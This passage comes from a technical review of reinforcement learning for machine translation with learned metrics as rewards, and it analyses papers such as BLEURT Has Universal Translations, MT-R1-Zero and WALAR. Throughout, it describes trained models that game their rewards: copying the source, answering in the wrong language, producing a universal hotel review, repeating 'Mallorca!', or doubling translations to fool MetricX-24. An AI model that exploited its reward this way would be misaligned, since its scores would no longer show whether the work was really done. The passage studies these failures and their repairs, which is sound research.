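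LaBSE is a multilingual encoder, and its score is the cosine similarity between its vectors for the source and the output. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues included it to guard against fluent translations that stray from the source. It may help with hallucinations, which RAFT+ cannot detect. But it does not protect against copying, because a copy gets the maximum score of 1, as it does from XLMRScore. If a correct translation scored 0.85 on LaBSE and 0.80 on CometKiwi, a copy would score higher overall whenever CometKiwi gave it more than 0.65.

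Nothing in the reward checks length or language. The safeguards limit how far the system can move instead:

- Training changes only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) and leaves the original model frozen.
- A penalty discourages large changes in the output probabilities.
- The researchers test the system on 100 sentences every 50 steps and keep the best version.

Training outputs are also limited to 64 tokens, which prevents very long translations. Each set of added weights is used for only one target language, so a system cannot learn to output the target language of another direction, as it could in He and colleagues' four-direction models.

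With these safeguards, chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) rose for all 13 languages in the main experiment, with the largest gain, 5.03 points, for Traditional Chinese. In a small blind test of the 600-million-parameter model, one annotator per language compared the trained and original systems on 50 sentences. The Traditional Chinese annotator preferred the trained system 68% of the time and the original 8%. The Turkish, Bengali and Polish annotators showed no significant preference.

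The Tibetan results depended heavily on which training checkpoint was used. The smaller model gained 3.01 points in the main experiment, which ran for about 3,000 steps. In a second experiment with 10,000 steps, the best checkpoint of each model still improved, but without early stopping chrF++ fell below 2.0 for both.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blame the GRPO formula's division by the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. Late in training, all twelve candidates for a sentence score nearly the same, so the standard deviation approaches zero and dividing by it turns meaningless differences into strong training signals. A poor reward may also have contributed. Before training, they had scored six versions of each sentence, from the human translation down to nonsense, and correlated the scores with the true order, where −1 would be perfect. CometKiwi's correlation was between −0.81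 and −0.95 for the other languages but only −0.12 for Tibetan, so half of the Tibetan reward was close to noise.

The study does not settle which explanation is right, because it reports no rates of length errors, copying or wrong-language output, and describes the collapsed Tibetan text only as degenerate. Any of these errors could produce a low chrF++ score. It also does not show that the penalty on changing the output probabilities is unnecessary. Removing it made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on Basque and Traditional Chinese, and compared the best versions.

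The missing error rates also make the largest gain, for Traditional Chinese, harder to interpret. The original NLLB often mixes Traditional and Simplified characters, so the gain may come partly from using the right script more often. The checks in RAFT+ would not have settled this, since lingua has a single category for Chinese. Lingua also does not support Tibetan.

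## BLEURT's hotel review, and rewards that also count matching words

Metrics that use a reference translation can fail in a similar way to QE models, which score translations without one, so the missing reference may not fully explain these training failures. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation systems on BLEURT, which compares the output with a reference and ignores the source. Their English–German system ended up translating hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same hotel review, and BLEURT gave the review high scores.

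### Minimum risk training

Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training, the method that He and colleagues later tried with a QE reward. It followed ordinary training on human translations and used twelve candidates per sentence, found by beam search. Each candidate $i$ has a risk $\Delta_i$, which is low when the metric's score is high. Training lowers the expected risk $\mathcal{R}$, the candidates' average risk weighted by probability. If candidate $i$ has probability $P_i$ and makes up a share $w_i$ of the candidates' total probability, then

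$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \log P_i} = w_i\,(\Delta_i - \mathcal{R}).$$

The push towards a low-risk candidate is therefore stronger when the candidate is already probable.

A good translation usually fits only its own source sentence, so training reinforces it only on that sentence. A text that scores well against any reference can be reinforced on every sentence for which it is a candidate, which probably helps it spread once it starts to appear.

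Yan and colleagues used a small translation model for each direction between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. They trained on one metric at a time and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

### One text for every reference

The German review praises the hotel's location and staff twice. It is stilted and contains a non-word, *hilfehilfsbereit* (roughly "help-helpful"). BLEURT scores it 0.8693 against the reference "123", 0.8970 against "a", and 0.8341 against an English sentence about sunshine.

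These are very high scores. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same version of BLEURT to score translations by Gemini-2.5-Pro, a strong general language model. Its translations from English into seven European languages averaged 0.69.

The system produced the review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. Another 386 outputs differed from it only in one capital letter, so these two texts made up 36% of the output. Yan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every output is different. It was 6.58 bits, about the same as for 96 equally common texts. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

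The next table shows how other metrics changed when each metric was used as the reward for English–German. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric used as reward | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE (reference only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −80% | −574% | −397% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE (reference only) | −32% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |
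| UniTE (source and reference) | −39% | −2% | −4% | +22% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% | +4% |

BERTScore compares token vectors from the translation and the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given another.

With BLEURT as the reward, the result depended on the direction of translation.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | Training steps to highest BLEURT |
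|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | 5,750 |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | 3,500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | 1,400 |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1% | 100 |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7% | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −4% | 250 |

In the three directions into English, BLEURT soon stopped rising and training on it did little damage. In the other three, it kept rising for much longer while BLEU fell. BLEURT rose most in the two runs that destroyed the translations, so a large gain on the training metric was a bad sign here.

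### "Mallorca!"

BARTScore failed even more widely. When it was the reward for German–English, the system's most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times, which it gave for 141 sentences. The second most common, given for 137, was a shorter string of the same word.

For translation into English, Yan and colleagues computed BARTScore by comparing the output with a reference. For translation from English, they used the probability of the output given the source, without a reference. BLEU fell by 100% in all three runs without a reference. In the runs with one, it fell by 99.7% for German–English, 98% for Chinese–English and only 8% for Finnish–English. Including a reference therefore did not prevent collapse in two of the three runs. The two versions of BARTScore also use different language models, so this comparison cannot isolate the reference's effect.

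Another variant rewarded the probability of the reference given the output. During training, the system learned endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. This resembles the overlong outputs in He and colleagues' runs, but it happened even though the metric compared each output with a correct translation.

### Why the metrics accept these texts

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the English–German training set, which contains many similar reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A system trained on many such sentences can easily produce them, even when the source is about something else.

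The review can spread only if BLEURT also overrates it. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT has a related bias because it was trained on human ratings and a large amount of artificial data, both of which draw on translation corpora. They attribute BARTScore's weakness to its use of probability as a score, since a word that has already appeared ten times in a row is easy to predict.

The evidence for the data explanation is indirect, since the researchers did not remove the reviews and retrain. They used the same corpus for German–English, where BLEURT caused no collapse, so frequent reviews in the translation data are not enough to cause one. Such reviews don't seem necessary either, because English–Chinese also collapsed with a different corpus. The reviews explain why the German text is about a hotel better than they explain why BLEURT gives bad translations high scores. The text is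 also too odd to have been simply copied from the data. Training probably started from familiar phrases and moved towards whatever BLEURT scored highest.

### What a reference can and cannot prevent

A reference stops a reward from favouring these texts only if the score depends on the reference strongly enough. The BLEU score is zero for a hotel review that shares no words with the reference. BLEURT learns how much a mismatch with the reference should lower the score, and for this review the mismatch apparently lowers it very little.

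COMET and UniTE were much steadier, but training on them still had drawbacks. When UniTE used both source and reference, English–German BLEU fell from 28.4 to 17.3. Yan and colleagues think the trained systems may express the same meaning in different words. That is plausible, but the COMET score also fell by 4% in that run, so some of the loss may be real.

UniTE allows a rough comparison with QE, because He and colleagues used it without a reference and saw a severe collapse with low-resource NLLB. The reference may well have helped in the 2023 runs, but those systems also had more parallel data. Each had also learned only one target language, so it had little chance to drift into another, while He and colleagues' systems could write in three.

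Yan and colleagues also point out that their method finds a fault only when metrics disagree, so it would miss a weakness they all share. This matters for COMET and UniTE, which build on the same pretrained encoder. Their scores tended to rise and fall together, so a gain on one is weak evidence that a gain on the other is real.

### Two repairs

The simpler repair keeps some ordinary translation training in the mix. The combined loss is

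$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}$ is the expected risk and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the usual loss, which falls as the reference becomes more probable. Every update then pulls the system towards the correct translation of that particular source. A single text cannot stay the most likely output for every sentence if this pull is strong enough.

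Yan and colleagues tested this on English–German with BLEURT as the reward. Results were best with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the learned metrics improved. Minimum risk training alone improved the learned metrics more before it collapsed, but BLEU and BERTScore were already falling by then.

Their other fix is to combine two metrics in the reward. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore largely preserved BLEU scores and raised COMET and UniTE scores. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, slightly more than using COMET alone did. In both cases the entropy of the outputs returned to 11.55 bits, so the repeated reviews were gone.

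Yan and colleagues present both repairs as ways of adding word-level information, but COMET scores whole sentences. That combining BLEURT with COMET worked suggests that the second metric does not have to count words. It may only need to give low scores to the texts that the first one overrates.

The same reasoning applies when a reward adds BLEU to a QE score. A copied source sentence can beat a correct translation only if

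$$\text{QE}(\text{copy}) - \text{QE}(\text{correct}) \;>\; \text{BLEU}(\text{correct}) - \text{BLEU}(\text{copy}).$$

Suppose the correct translation has a QE score of 0.80 and a BLEU of 0.30 (on a 0-to-1 scale), while the copy has 0.90 and 0.02. Adding the two scores gives the correct translation the higher reward, 1.10 against 0.92. But if the correct translation uses different words from the reference and its BLEU is only 0.05, its reward falls to 0.85, below the copy's. BLEU therefore gives the least protection when a system's good translations rarely match the reference, which is likely to be common in languages the system translates poorly.

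### MT-R1-Zero: BLEU, CometKiwi and their sum

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared BLEU, CometKiwi and the sum of the two as rewards. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a general language model, on 13,130 sentence pairs, half English–Chinese and half Chinese–English.

The model had to write its reasoning and then its translation, each between prescribed markers. An output in the wrong format got −3, and any other output got 1 plus its translation score. Training used GRPO with eight candidates per sentence, for one pass through the data, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

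The table shows the test results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The xCOMET scores use a reference.

| Reward | Chinese–English: BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET | English–Chinese: BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
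| Sum | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training on CometKiwi alone lowered English–Chinese BLEU by 8 points and raised xCOMET by almost 10. Feng and colleagues describe the resulting translations as faithful in meaning but further from the reference's wording. They report no copied, wrong-language or runaway output from this reward.

They do not report how often such outputs occurred either, so a small number could have gone unnoticed. A collapse like the one with BLEURT can be ruled out, because BLEU would have fallen close to zero. Freer wording is the most likely reason for most of the drop, although the evidence from xCOMET is not fully independent, since it belongs to the same family of metrics as CometKiwi. The 3-billion-parameter model had more room to improve, and training on CometKiwi raised its BLEU in both directions, including from 15.9 to 24.3 for English–Chinese.

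Training on BLEU alone worked poorly for Chinese–English, where both learned metrics fell by about 3 points. Training on the sum avoided this drop and lost only part of the CometKiwi gain. It also gave higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone, for both model sizes and both translation directions. The difference was less than 1 point for the larger model, but 2.6 points for the smaller one on English–Chinese.

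These gains in word overlap did not always carry over to other languages. On German–Chinese, which was not in the training data, the system trained on the sum scored 21.4 BLEU, compared with 22.8 for the one trained on CometKiwi and 37.0 for the one trained on BLEU.

### Learned rewards that held up alone

Other projects have also trained on a single learned metric without a reported collapse. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on data in ten languages, using BLEURT in one run and CometKiwi in another. A language model scored the translations out of 100. For translation from English into seven European languages, the score rose from 65.7 to 82.0 with BLEURT and to 75.4 with CometKiwi. BLEURT compares each output with a reference translation in the requested language, which may explain part of its lead. Yang and colleagues do not report wrong-language rates for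 either run.

The BLEURT run did not produce a universal hotel review. The starting model was very different from the small systems of 2023, and the training included a length penalty and an extra term that makes above-average candidates more probable. That term resembles the ordinary translation loss but uses the system's own output, so it steadies the training without correcting candidates that the metric overrates.

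Two reward models that Yang and colleagues trained themselves on Chinese–English data did much worse. They led the system to answer in English when the user had asked for another language. One of them improved Chinese–English translation but lowered the judge's score for the seven languages to 8.2.

A learned reward does not have to lower BLEU. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) compared BLEU and xCOMET as rewards for NLLB after ordinary training on parallel text. On English–German, training with the xCOMET reward left BLEU almost unchanged (43.07 before, 43.09 after). Two professional translators rated 200 sentences, and their average scores rose from 64.5 and 54.2 before reward training to 66.8 and 57.6 after it. They did not rate the system trained with the BLEU reward.

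### When one part of the sum drowns out the other

Adding BLEU to a QE score works only if the two scales are compatible. CometKiwi and BLEU both run from 0 to 1 in the MT-R1-Zero reward. With COMET-QE, adding BLEU would not have given the correct whisky translation the higher score, because BLEU adds at most 1 and a penalty of 1 would also have been too small.

In GRPO, what matters is how much each reward varies among the candidates for a sentence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that when the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the training signal is

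$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the system learns almost entirely from the more variable one.

They showed the effect on English–Chinese translation with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was the sum of BLEURT and a readability score, which varied more. A language detector classed 14.7% of the model's output as not Chinese before training and 68.7% after. BLEURT fell from 0.69 to 0.62, so it penalised the change, but the readability score outweighed it.

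Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by standardising each reward among the candidates before adding them, which reduced the non-Chinese share to 5.6%. Without standardising, a large penalty for non-Chinese output, similar to the language check in RAFT+, reduced it to 1.2%. However, if the candidates have nearly the same BLEU, standardising carries the risk suspected in the Tibetan collapse.

### The price of a word-overlap reward

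BLEU needs a reference translation for every training sentence, so a reward that includes it loses much of QE's appeal. For English and Chinese, references are easy to find, and the 13,130 pairs in the MT-R1-Zero experiment are very few by the standards of machine translation. Where the reference translations are poor, a reward based on BLEU would push the system towards their wording.

Anyone who has good references can also train on them directly. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues compared their reference-free reward with ordinary training on human translations of the same 997 sentences. After three passes through the data, ordinary training was ahead in Arabic (a gain of 1.27 chrF++ points against 0.10), Swahili, Turkish, Japanese, Yoruba and both forms of Chinese. The reward was ahead by about half a point in Basque, and the two methods differed little in Czech, Polish, Bengali and Belarusian.

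The Yoruba results show that using references does not solve every problem. Ordinary training raised Yoruba chrF++ by 1.56 points but lowered COMET-22 by 0.022, while the reward raised both scores, though it raised chrF++ by less. But with the larger NLLB model, the reward raised chrF++ by only 0.12 and lowered COMET-22 by 0.006, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect that the system was exploiting the reward. Including chrF++ in the reward might not have prevented this, since chrF++ rose too.

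Word alignment, which matches words in the translation to words in the source, offers a word-level check that needs no reference.

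## Reinforcement learning with MetricX-24 across 101 languages

In *Mending the Holes* (March 2026), Yifeng Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained language models to translate among 101 languages, with a reward that combined a QE score and word alignment. The training data contained only source sentences. A model trained with MetricX-24 as its only reward almost stopped writing in the requested language. Liu and colleagues fixed the reward in stages, and each fix exposed another fault. They call the final method WALAR.

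### Bad translations that MetricX-24 scores well

One of their examples is an English sentence to be translated into Chinese. It says that USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee both want sport to be as safe as possible, so that athletes can follow their dreams in a positive environment. The table shows how two metrics scored four bad outputs without using a reference translation. MetricX-24 scores are negated here, so 0 is the best and −25 the worst.

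| Output | MetricX-24 | xCOMET (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 | −99.19 (as printed) |
| Chinese translation with an added clause | −2.05 | 81.06 |
| Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |

The English paraphrase's xCOMET score of −99.19 must be a misprint, because xCOMET cannot go below 0. The minus sign probably came from the MetricX column. Without it, the paraphrase would have the highest xCOMET score of the four.

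MetricX-24 penalised each of these outputs by less than 5 points, the penalty for a single major error. The example shows that MetricX-24 barely penalises these faults, but not that it ranks them above a good translation, because the paper doesn't give the score of a correct Chinese translation.

Further examples show the same pattern in other languages.

| Requested translation | Overlong output | Wrong language | Paraphrase in the source language |
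|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | −3.11 | −1.85 (Portuguese) | – |
| English–Polish | −3.17 | −3.52 (Slovak) | – |
| English–Chinese | −3.70 | −3.59 (Japanese) | −0.66 |
| French–German | −0.29 | −0.35 (Italian) | −0.37 |

The English–Chinese source in this table is about a doorbell company whose founder could not hear his doorbell from his garage. In the overlong Chinese output, the company instead used doorbells to attract customers. The English paraphrase keeps the meaning and loses fewer points than it would for one minor error.

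Combining the two metrics would not have solved the problem. xCOMET penalises the added clause in the gymnastics example more heavily than MetricX-24 does, but both give the Korean translation a high score.

### A reference that the system writes itself

The repeated translation appeared in a preliminary experiment that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, with a reward that used only the QE score. The model learned to write a translation, then the heading "Chinese translation:", then the same translation again, and after training it did this in 100% of cases. Liu and colleagues never saw this in the larger models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca.

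They call the second copy a self-generated reference and blame how Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24. The training inputs joined the texts into one sequence, sometimes with a reference and sometimes without. An output that contains the translation twice therefore makes the input look like a source, a translation and a perfectly matching reference.

The example fits this explanation. The Chinese text translates "USA Gymnastics" as a general sports association and never mentions gymnastics. Comparing it with a real reference would have revealed the omission, but a copy of the translation used as the reference has the same omission.

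MetricX-24 relies heavily on a reference when it has one, so a false reference could strongly affect the score. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested a smaller version of the model on 6,902 examples, replacing first the source and then the reference with unsuitable text. A bad source raised the penalty by 9.2 points on average and a bad reference by 12.4. For translation out of English, the two effects were almost equal, at 10.8 and 10.7.

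Still, nobody has shown that the second copy works in this way, and MetricX-24 might just tolerate repetition. Scoring the same doubled texts with a model trained without references would test this directly. Google's *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes such a QE-only model, although the team chose another hybrid as its main entry because a hybrid can handle inputs with and without references.

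The trick is easy to block, because the length check in RAFT+ would reject a doubled translation.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

WALAR trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The older PPO algorithm needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the candidates for the same input.

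WALAR samples eight candidates for each source sentence. With $A_k$ for candidate $k$'s advantage (its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations), the update raises

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \min\big(\rho_k A_k,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_k,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_k\big) \;-\; 0.01\, D_{\text{KL}} .$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the candidate's new probability divided by its probability when the system sampled it. Candidates with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. The clip function removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has moved 20% in the desired direction. The last term, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the system has moved from its starting point.

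An example shows how strongly dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences, the effect that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blamed for the Tibetan collapse. Suppose seven candidates get the same reward and the eighth gets $g$ more. The average lies $g/8$ above the seven, so the winner is $7g/8$ above the average. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\left[\left(\frac{7g}{8}\right)^2 + 7\left(\frac{g}{8}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,g ,$$

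and the winner's advantage is

$$\frac{7g/8}{\sqrt{7}\,g/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65 .$$

The gap $g$ has cancelled out. If a Korean output scores −2.36 and seven Chinese ones score −2.37, the Korean output gets the same push as if the Chinese ones had scored −20. (Programs that compute the standard deviation with 7 in place of 8 in the denominator get 2.47. Many also add a tiny constant to it, which matters only when the gap is tiny too.)

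Real candidates seldom tie, and any spread among the other seven lowers the winner's advantage below $\sqrt 7$, the largest value possible in a group of eight. But the example shows why it is a problem when a QE model scores a wrong output highest, even if the margin is very small.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. The winner's advantage would then be $7g/8$, or about 0.009 for a gap of 0.01. The proposal comes from work on mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a group split 7–1 has a smaller standard deviation than an evenly split one, so its advantages are larger. With rewards of 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.5, a modest difference. The standard deviation of QE scores can fall far below 0.33, so leaving out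 the division could matter much more in translation. Liu and colleagues kept the division and did not test the alternative.

When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the system learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent. They are common when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but a QE model rarely gives eight different texts exactly the same score.

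### Training on MetricX-24 alone

The most detailed experiments used LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a Llama model that its developers had extended to more than 100 languages. Liu and colleagues trained it in one pass over 254,000 sentences of news text in 22 source languages, with 250 sentences for each of 1,016 language directions.

They kept only directions in which a model's starting spBLEU was between 1 and 20, to avoid those that were too easy or too hard for it. Measuring spBLEU requires reference translations, so selecting the directions relied on some parallel text even though the training did not.

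The test set was FLORES-101, which has the same sentences in 101 languages. The tests covered translation into and out of seven of these languages (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili), for a total of 1,414 directions. The next table shows how often the output was in the wrong language and how long it was.

| | Before training | MetricX-24 only | With language check | With language check and word alignment | References |
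|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83.02 | 40.00 | 79.09 | 65.24 | 62.04 |

When MetricX-24 was the only reward, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The penalty for moving away from the starting system did not prevent this, at least with a weight of 0.01.

Wrong-language output was fairly common from the start, unlike the rare errors in He and colleagues' runs. If 7.67% of candidates are in the wrong language and are spread randomly across groups, 47% of groups of eight contain at least one. But they probably cluster in the languages the system writes badly, where they are also most likely to outscore the other candidates. MetricX-24 doesn't take the requested language as an input, so a system that writes poor Xhosa and good English can raise its score by answering in English.

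Liu and colleagues do not report which languages the system switched to. They say models trained this way repeat the source, but their examples show paraphrases of the source and translations into other languages.

The fall in length to 40 tokens, against an average of 62 in the references, may not be the severe omission it appears to be, because the language also changed and languages differ greatly in how many tokens they need. Liu and colleagues limited training sentences to 10 to 50 tokens for English and 50 to 230 for Hindi, based on the lengths of FLORES-101 texts. A system that switched from Hindi to English could therefore produce far fewer tokens without leaving anything out.

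Liu and colleagues set xCOMET to 0 for any output in the wrong language. The average score in this run was 0.01 out of 100 for translation out of the seven languages and 0.13 for translation into them. These averages are puzzling because if the 7.57% of outputs in the right language had scored 50, the average would have been nearly 4. Either those outputs also scored close to 0, or the averages and the 7.57% figure cover different sets of languages.

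### The language check and the fault it exposed

The first fix gives any output in the wrong language a reward of −25, the lowest score on the MetricX-24 scale, so it can never score higher than an output in the right language. Liu and colleagues identified languages with GlotLID, which covers more than 1,600, compared with 75 for the detector in RAFT+.

When all eight candidates in a group fail the check, they all get −25, so the group provides no training signal. The system therefore cannot learn from this penalty to write a language it never produces on its own. Excluding directions with an spBLEU below 1 probably removed many such cases.

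The check reduced wrong-language output to 3.96%, below its level before training. For translation out of the seven languages, xCOMET rose from 65.73 to 70.84, but spBLEU fell from 15.73 to 12.38, so the output shared fewer words with the references than before training.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to over-translation, output that adds content the source lacks. The average length only partly supports this. The output averaged 79 tokens, much longer than the references, but the untrained system's output averaged 83. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained system adds a sentence to a Swahili translation about a medical trial.

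An average could hide a change in the kind of padding. For example, the untrained system may have produced a few outputs that were far too long, and the trained one many slightly padded translations. The new output may also have used freer wording, as seems to have happened when Feng and colleagues trained on CometKiwi alone. The reported figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

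### Word alignment as a reward

The second repair rewards translations whose words can be matched with words in the source. A multilingual encoder, BGE-M3, turns each word of both texts into a vector that depends on its context. Each source word's similarities to all the words in the translation are rescaled to sum to 1, and so are each translation word's similarities to all the words in the source. Two words count as a match if their rescaled similarity exceeds 0.001 in both directions.

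Let $m$ be the number of words in the source, $n$ the number in the translation and $a$ the number of matched pairs. The precision $P$ and recall $R$ are

$$P = \frac{a}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{a}{m} ,$$

and the alignment score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2a}{m+n} .$$

Added words lower precision, and omitted content lowers recall. The next table applies the formula to the earlier sentence about the train to Vienna, using matches made by hand.

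| Output | Matched pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct English translation | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The same with advice to passengers | 9 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| "The train." | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| French translation | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copied German source | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score handles both kinds of length error well. However, it doesn't detect wrong-language output in French, and it gives copied source text a perfect score, so it works only alongside a language check.

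Even with the check, the system could gain by copying single words. For example, it might write "The Zug to Vienna leaves an hour später heute", leaving three of the nine words in German. All nine words still match the source, so F1 stays at 0.95. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that training could produce such mixtures and that GlotLID alone often failed to flag them.

WALAR therefore uses MaskLID, a program that finds passages in a second language within a text, and removes those passages before calculating the alignment score. If MaskLID finds all three German words in the example, six words and six matches remain, and F1 falls to 0.75.

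The complete reward for a source $x$ and an output $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language,} \\ r_{\text{QE}}(x,y) + \alpha\, F(x,y') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{QE}}$ is the MetricX-24 score (from −25 to 0), $y'$ is the output without the masked passages, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the alignment score. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20. The penalty is then about 4 points for the three German words, nearly as much as for a major error, and almost 8 for the advice to passengers.

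*TAT-R1* (2025) had already used word alignment as a reward, together with COMET. It compared the output's alignments with those of a reference, so it needed parallel text, whereas WALAR aligns the output only with the source.

Alignment also offers some protection against hallucinations, which pass the checks in RAFT+. If "museum" and "opens" in the output "The museum in Vienna opens an hour later today" have no match in the German sentence, F1 is 0.74 and the output scores about 4 points lower than the correct translation.

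The drawback is a bias towards word-for-word translation. "Today's Vienna train leaves an hour later" is a correct and natural translation. Each of its seven words has a match, but three German words have none, so F1 is 0.82. It scores about 2.5 points worse than the more literal version, a difference equivalent to two or three minor errors. The bias could be stronger in languages that often express the content of several source words in one.

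The formula may also reward a system for repeating its translation. It counts matched pairs of words, and the threshold of 0.001 is low enough for one source word to match several words in the output. If a ten-word source matched both copies of a ten-word translation, there would be 20 pairs and F1 would be 40/30, or 1.33. The software may count matches differently than the formula as written, and WALAR's output shows no sign of doubling, with 65 tokens against 62 in the references.

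Word alignment also requires text that is divided into words, so Liu and colleagues excluded target languages written without spaces between words. The exception was Chinese, which they split into words with a program.

### The full ablation

Liu and colleagues trained the LLaMAX model with successively more complete versions of the reward to measure what each part contributes. In the table, wrong-language output again scores 0 on xCOMET.

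| Reward | Out of the seven languages: spBLEU | xCOMET | Into the seven languages: spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.73 | 65.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX-24 only | 1.47 | 0.01 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| With language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| With language check and word alignment (WALAR) | 18.11 | 70.25 | 20.87 | 72.43 |
| WALAR, trained on all directions | 17.75 | 70.09 | 20.73 | 71.62 |

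Word alignment raised spBLEU by 5.7 points in one group and 7.2 in the other, bringing it above its starting value. xCOMET fell by about half a point in both. In the paper's table, the language check alone scored slightly higher than WALAR on xCOMET, although the text describes WALAR as best on both metrics.

Some of the gain in spBLEU may come from more literal wording, which tends to share more words with a reference without necessarily making the translation better. But some of the gain must be real, because the average length also moved from 79 tokens to within about three tokens of the references' average. Padding therefore probably contributed to the earlier drop.

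For the last row, Liu and colleagues trained on all directions, not just those with a starting spBLEU between 1 and 20. The scores were only slightly lower. This is useful for languages without reference translations, where a trainer could not select directions by spBLEU.

The xCOMET scores before training do not match the paper's main results, where the same model averages 62.89 when translating out of the seven languages and 67.05 when translating into them. The spBLEU scores do match. Using the lower xCOMET scores from the main results as the baseline would make the gain from each repaired reward two to three points larger, but the trained systems would rank in the same order.

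The ablation has no run with word alignment but without the language check, and none without MaskLID. The only evidence that masking is needed therefore comes from the preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no numbers. Other researchers could run the missing ablations fairly easily, because the software on LeiLiLab's *WALAR* page has a separate switch for each of the three components.

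### How much weight to give alignment

Liu and colleagues also trained the LLaMAX model with six values of $\alpha$, keeping the language check throughout. These are the averages on the FLORES-101 validation set.

| Weight $\alpha$ | spBLEU | MetricX-24 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
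| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 produces 80% of the spBLEU gain achieved at a weight of 20, and gives the highest xCOMET score. Raising it from 5 to 20 adds another 1.4 spBLEU points but lowers both learned metrics.

Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than the learned metrics. Those metrics are less reliable for rare languages, and training on MetricX-24 may have inflated their scores. This is reasonable, but spBLEU has the opposite problem if alignment makes translations more literal. A weight of 5 or 10 seems at least as defensible.

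At a setting of 25, spBLEU drops by 3 points. The paper calls this setting the worst on all three metrics, although spBLEU was even lower at a setting of 0. It does not explain the drop. The system may have overoptimised the alignment score itself, gaining matches while its grammar or meaning got worse. However, there seems to have been only one run per setting, so the drop could also be due to an unlucky run.

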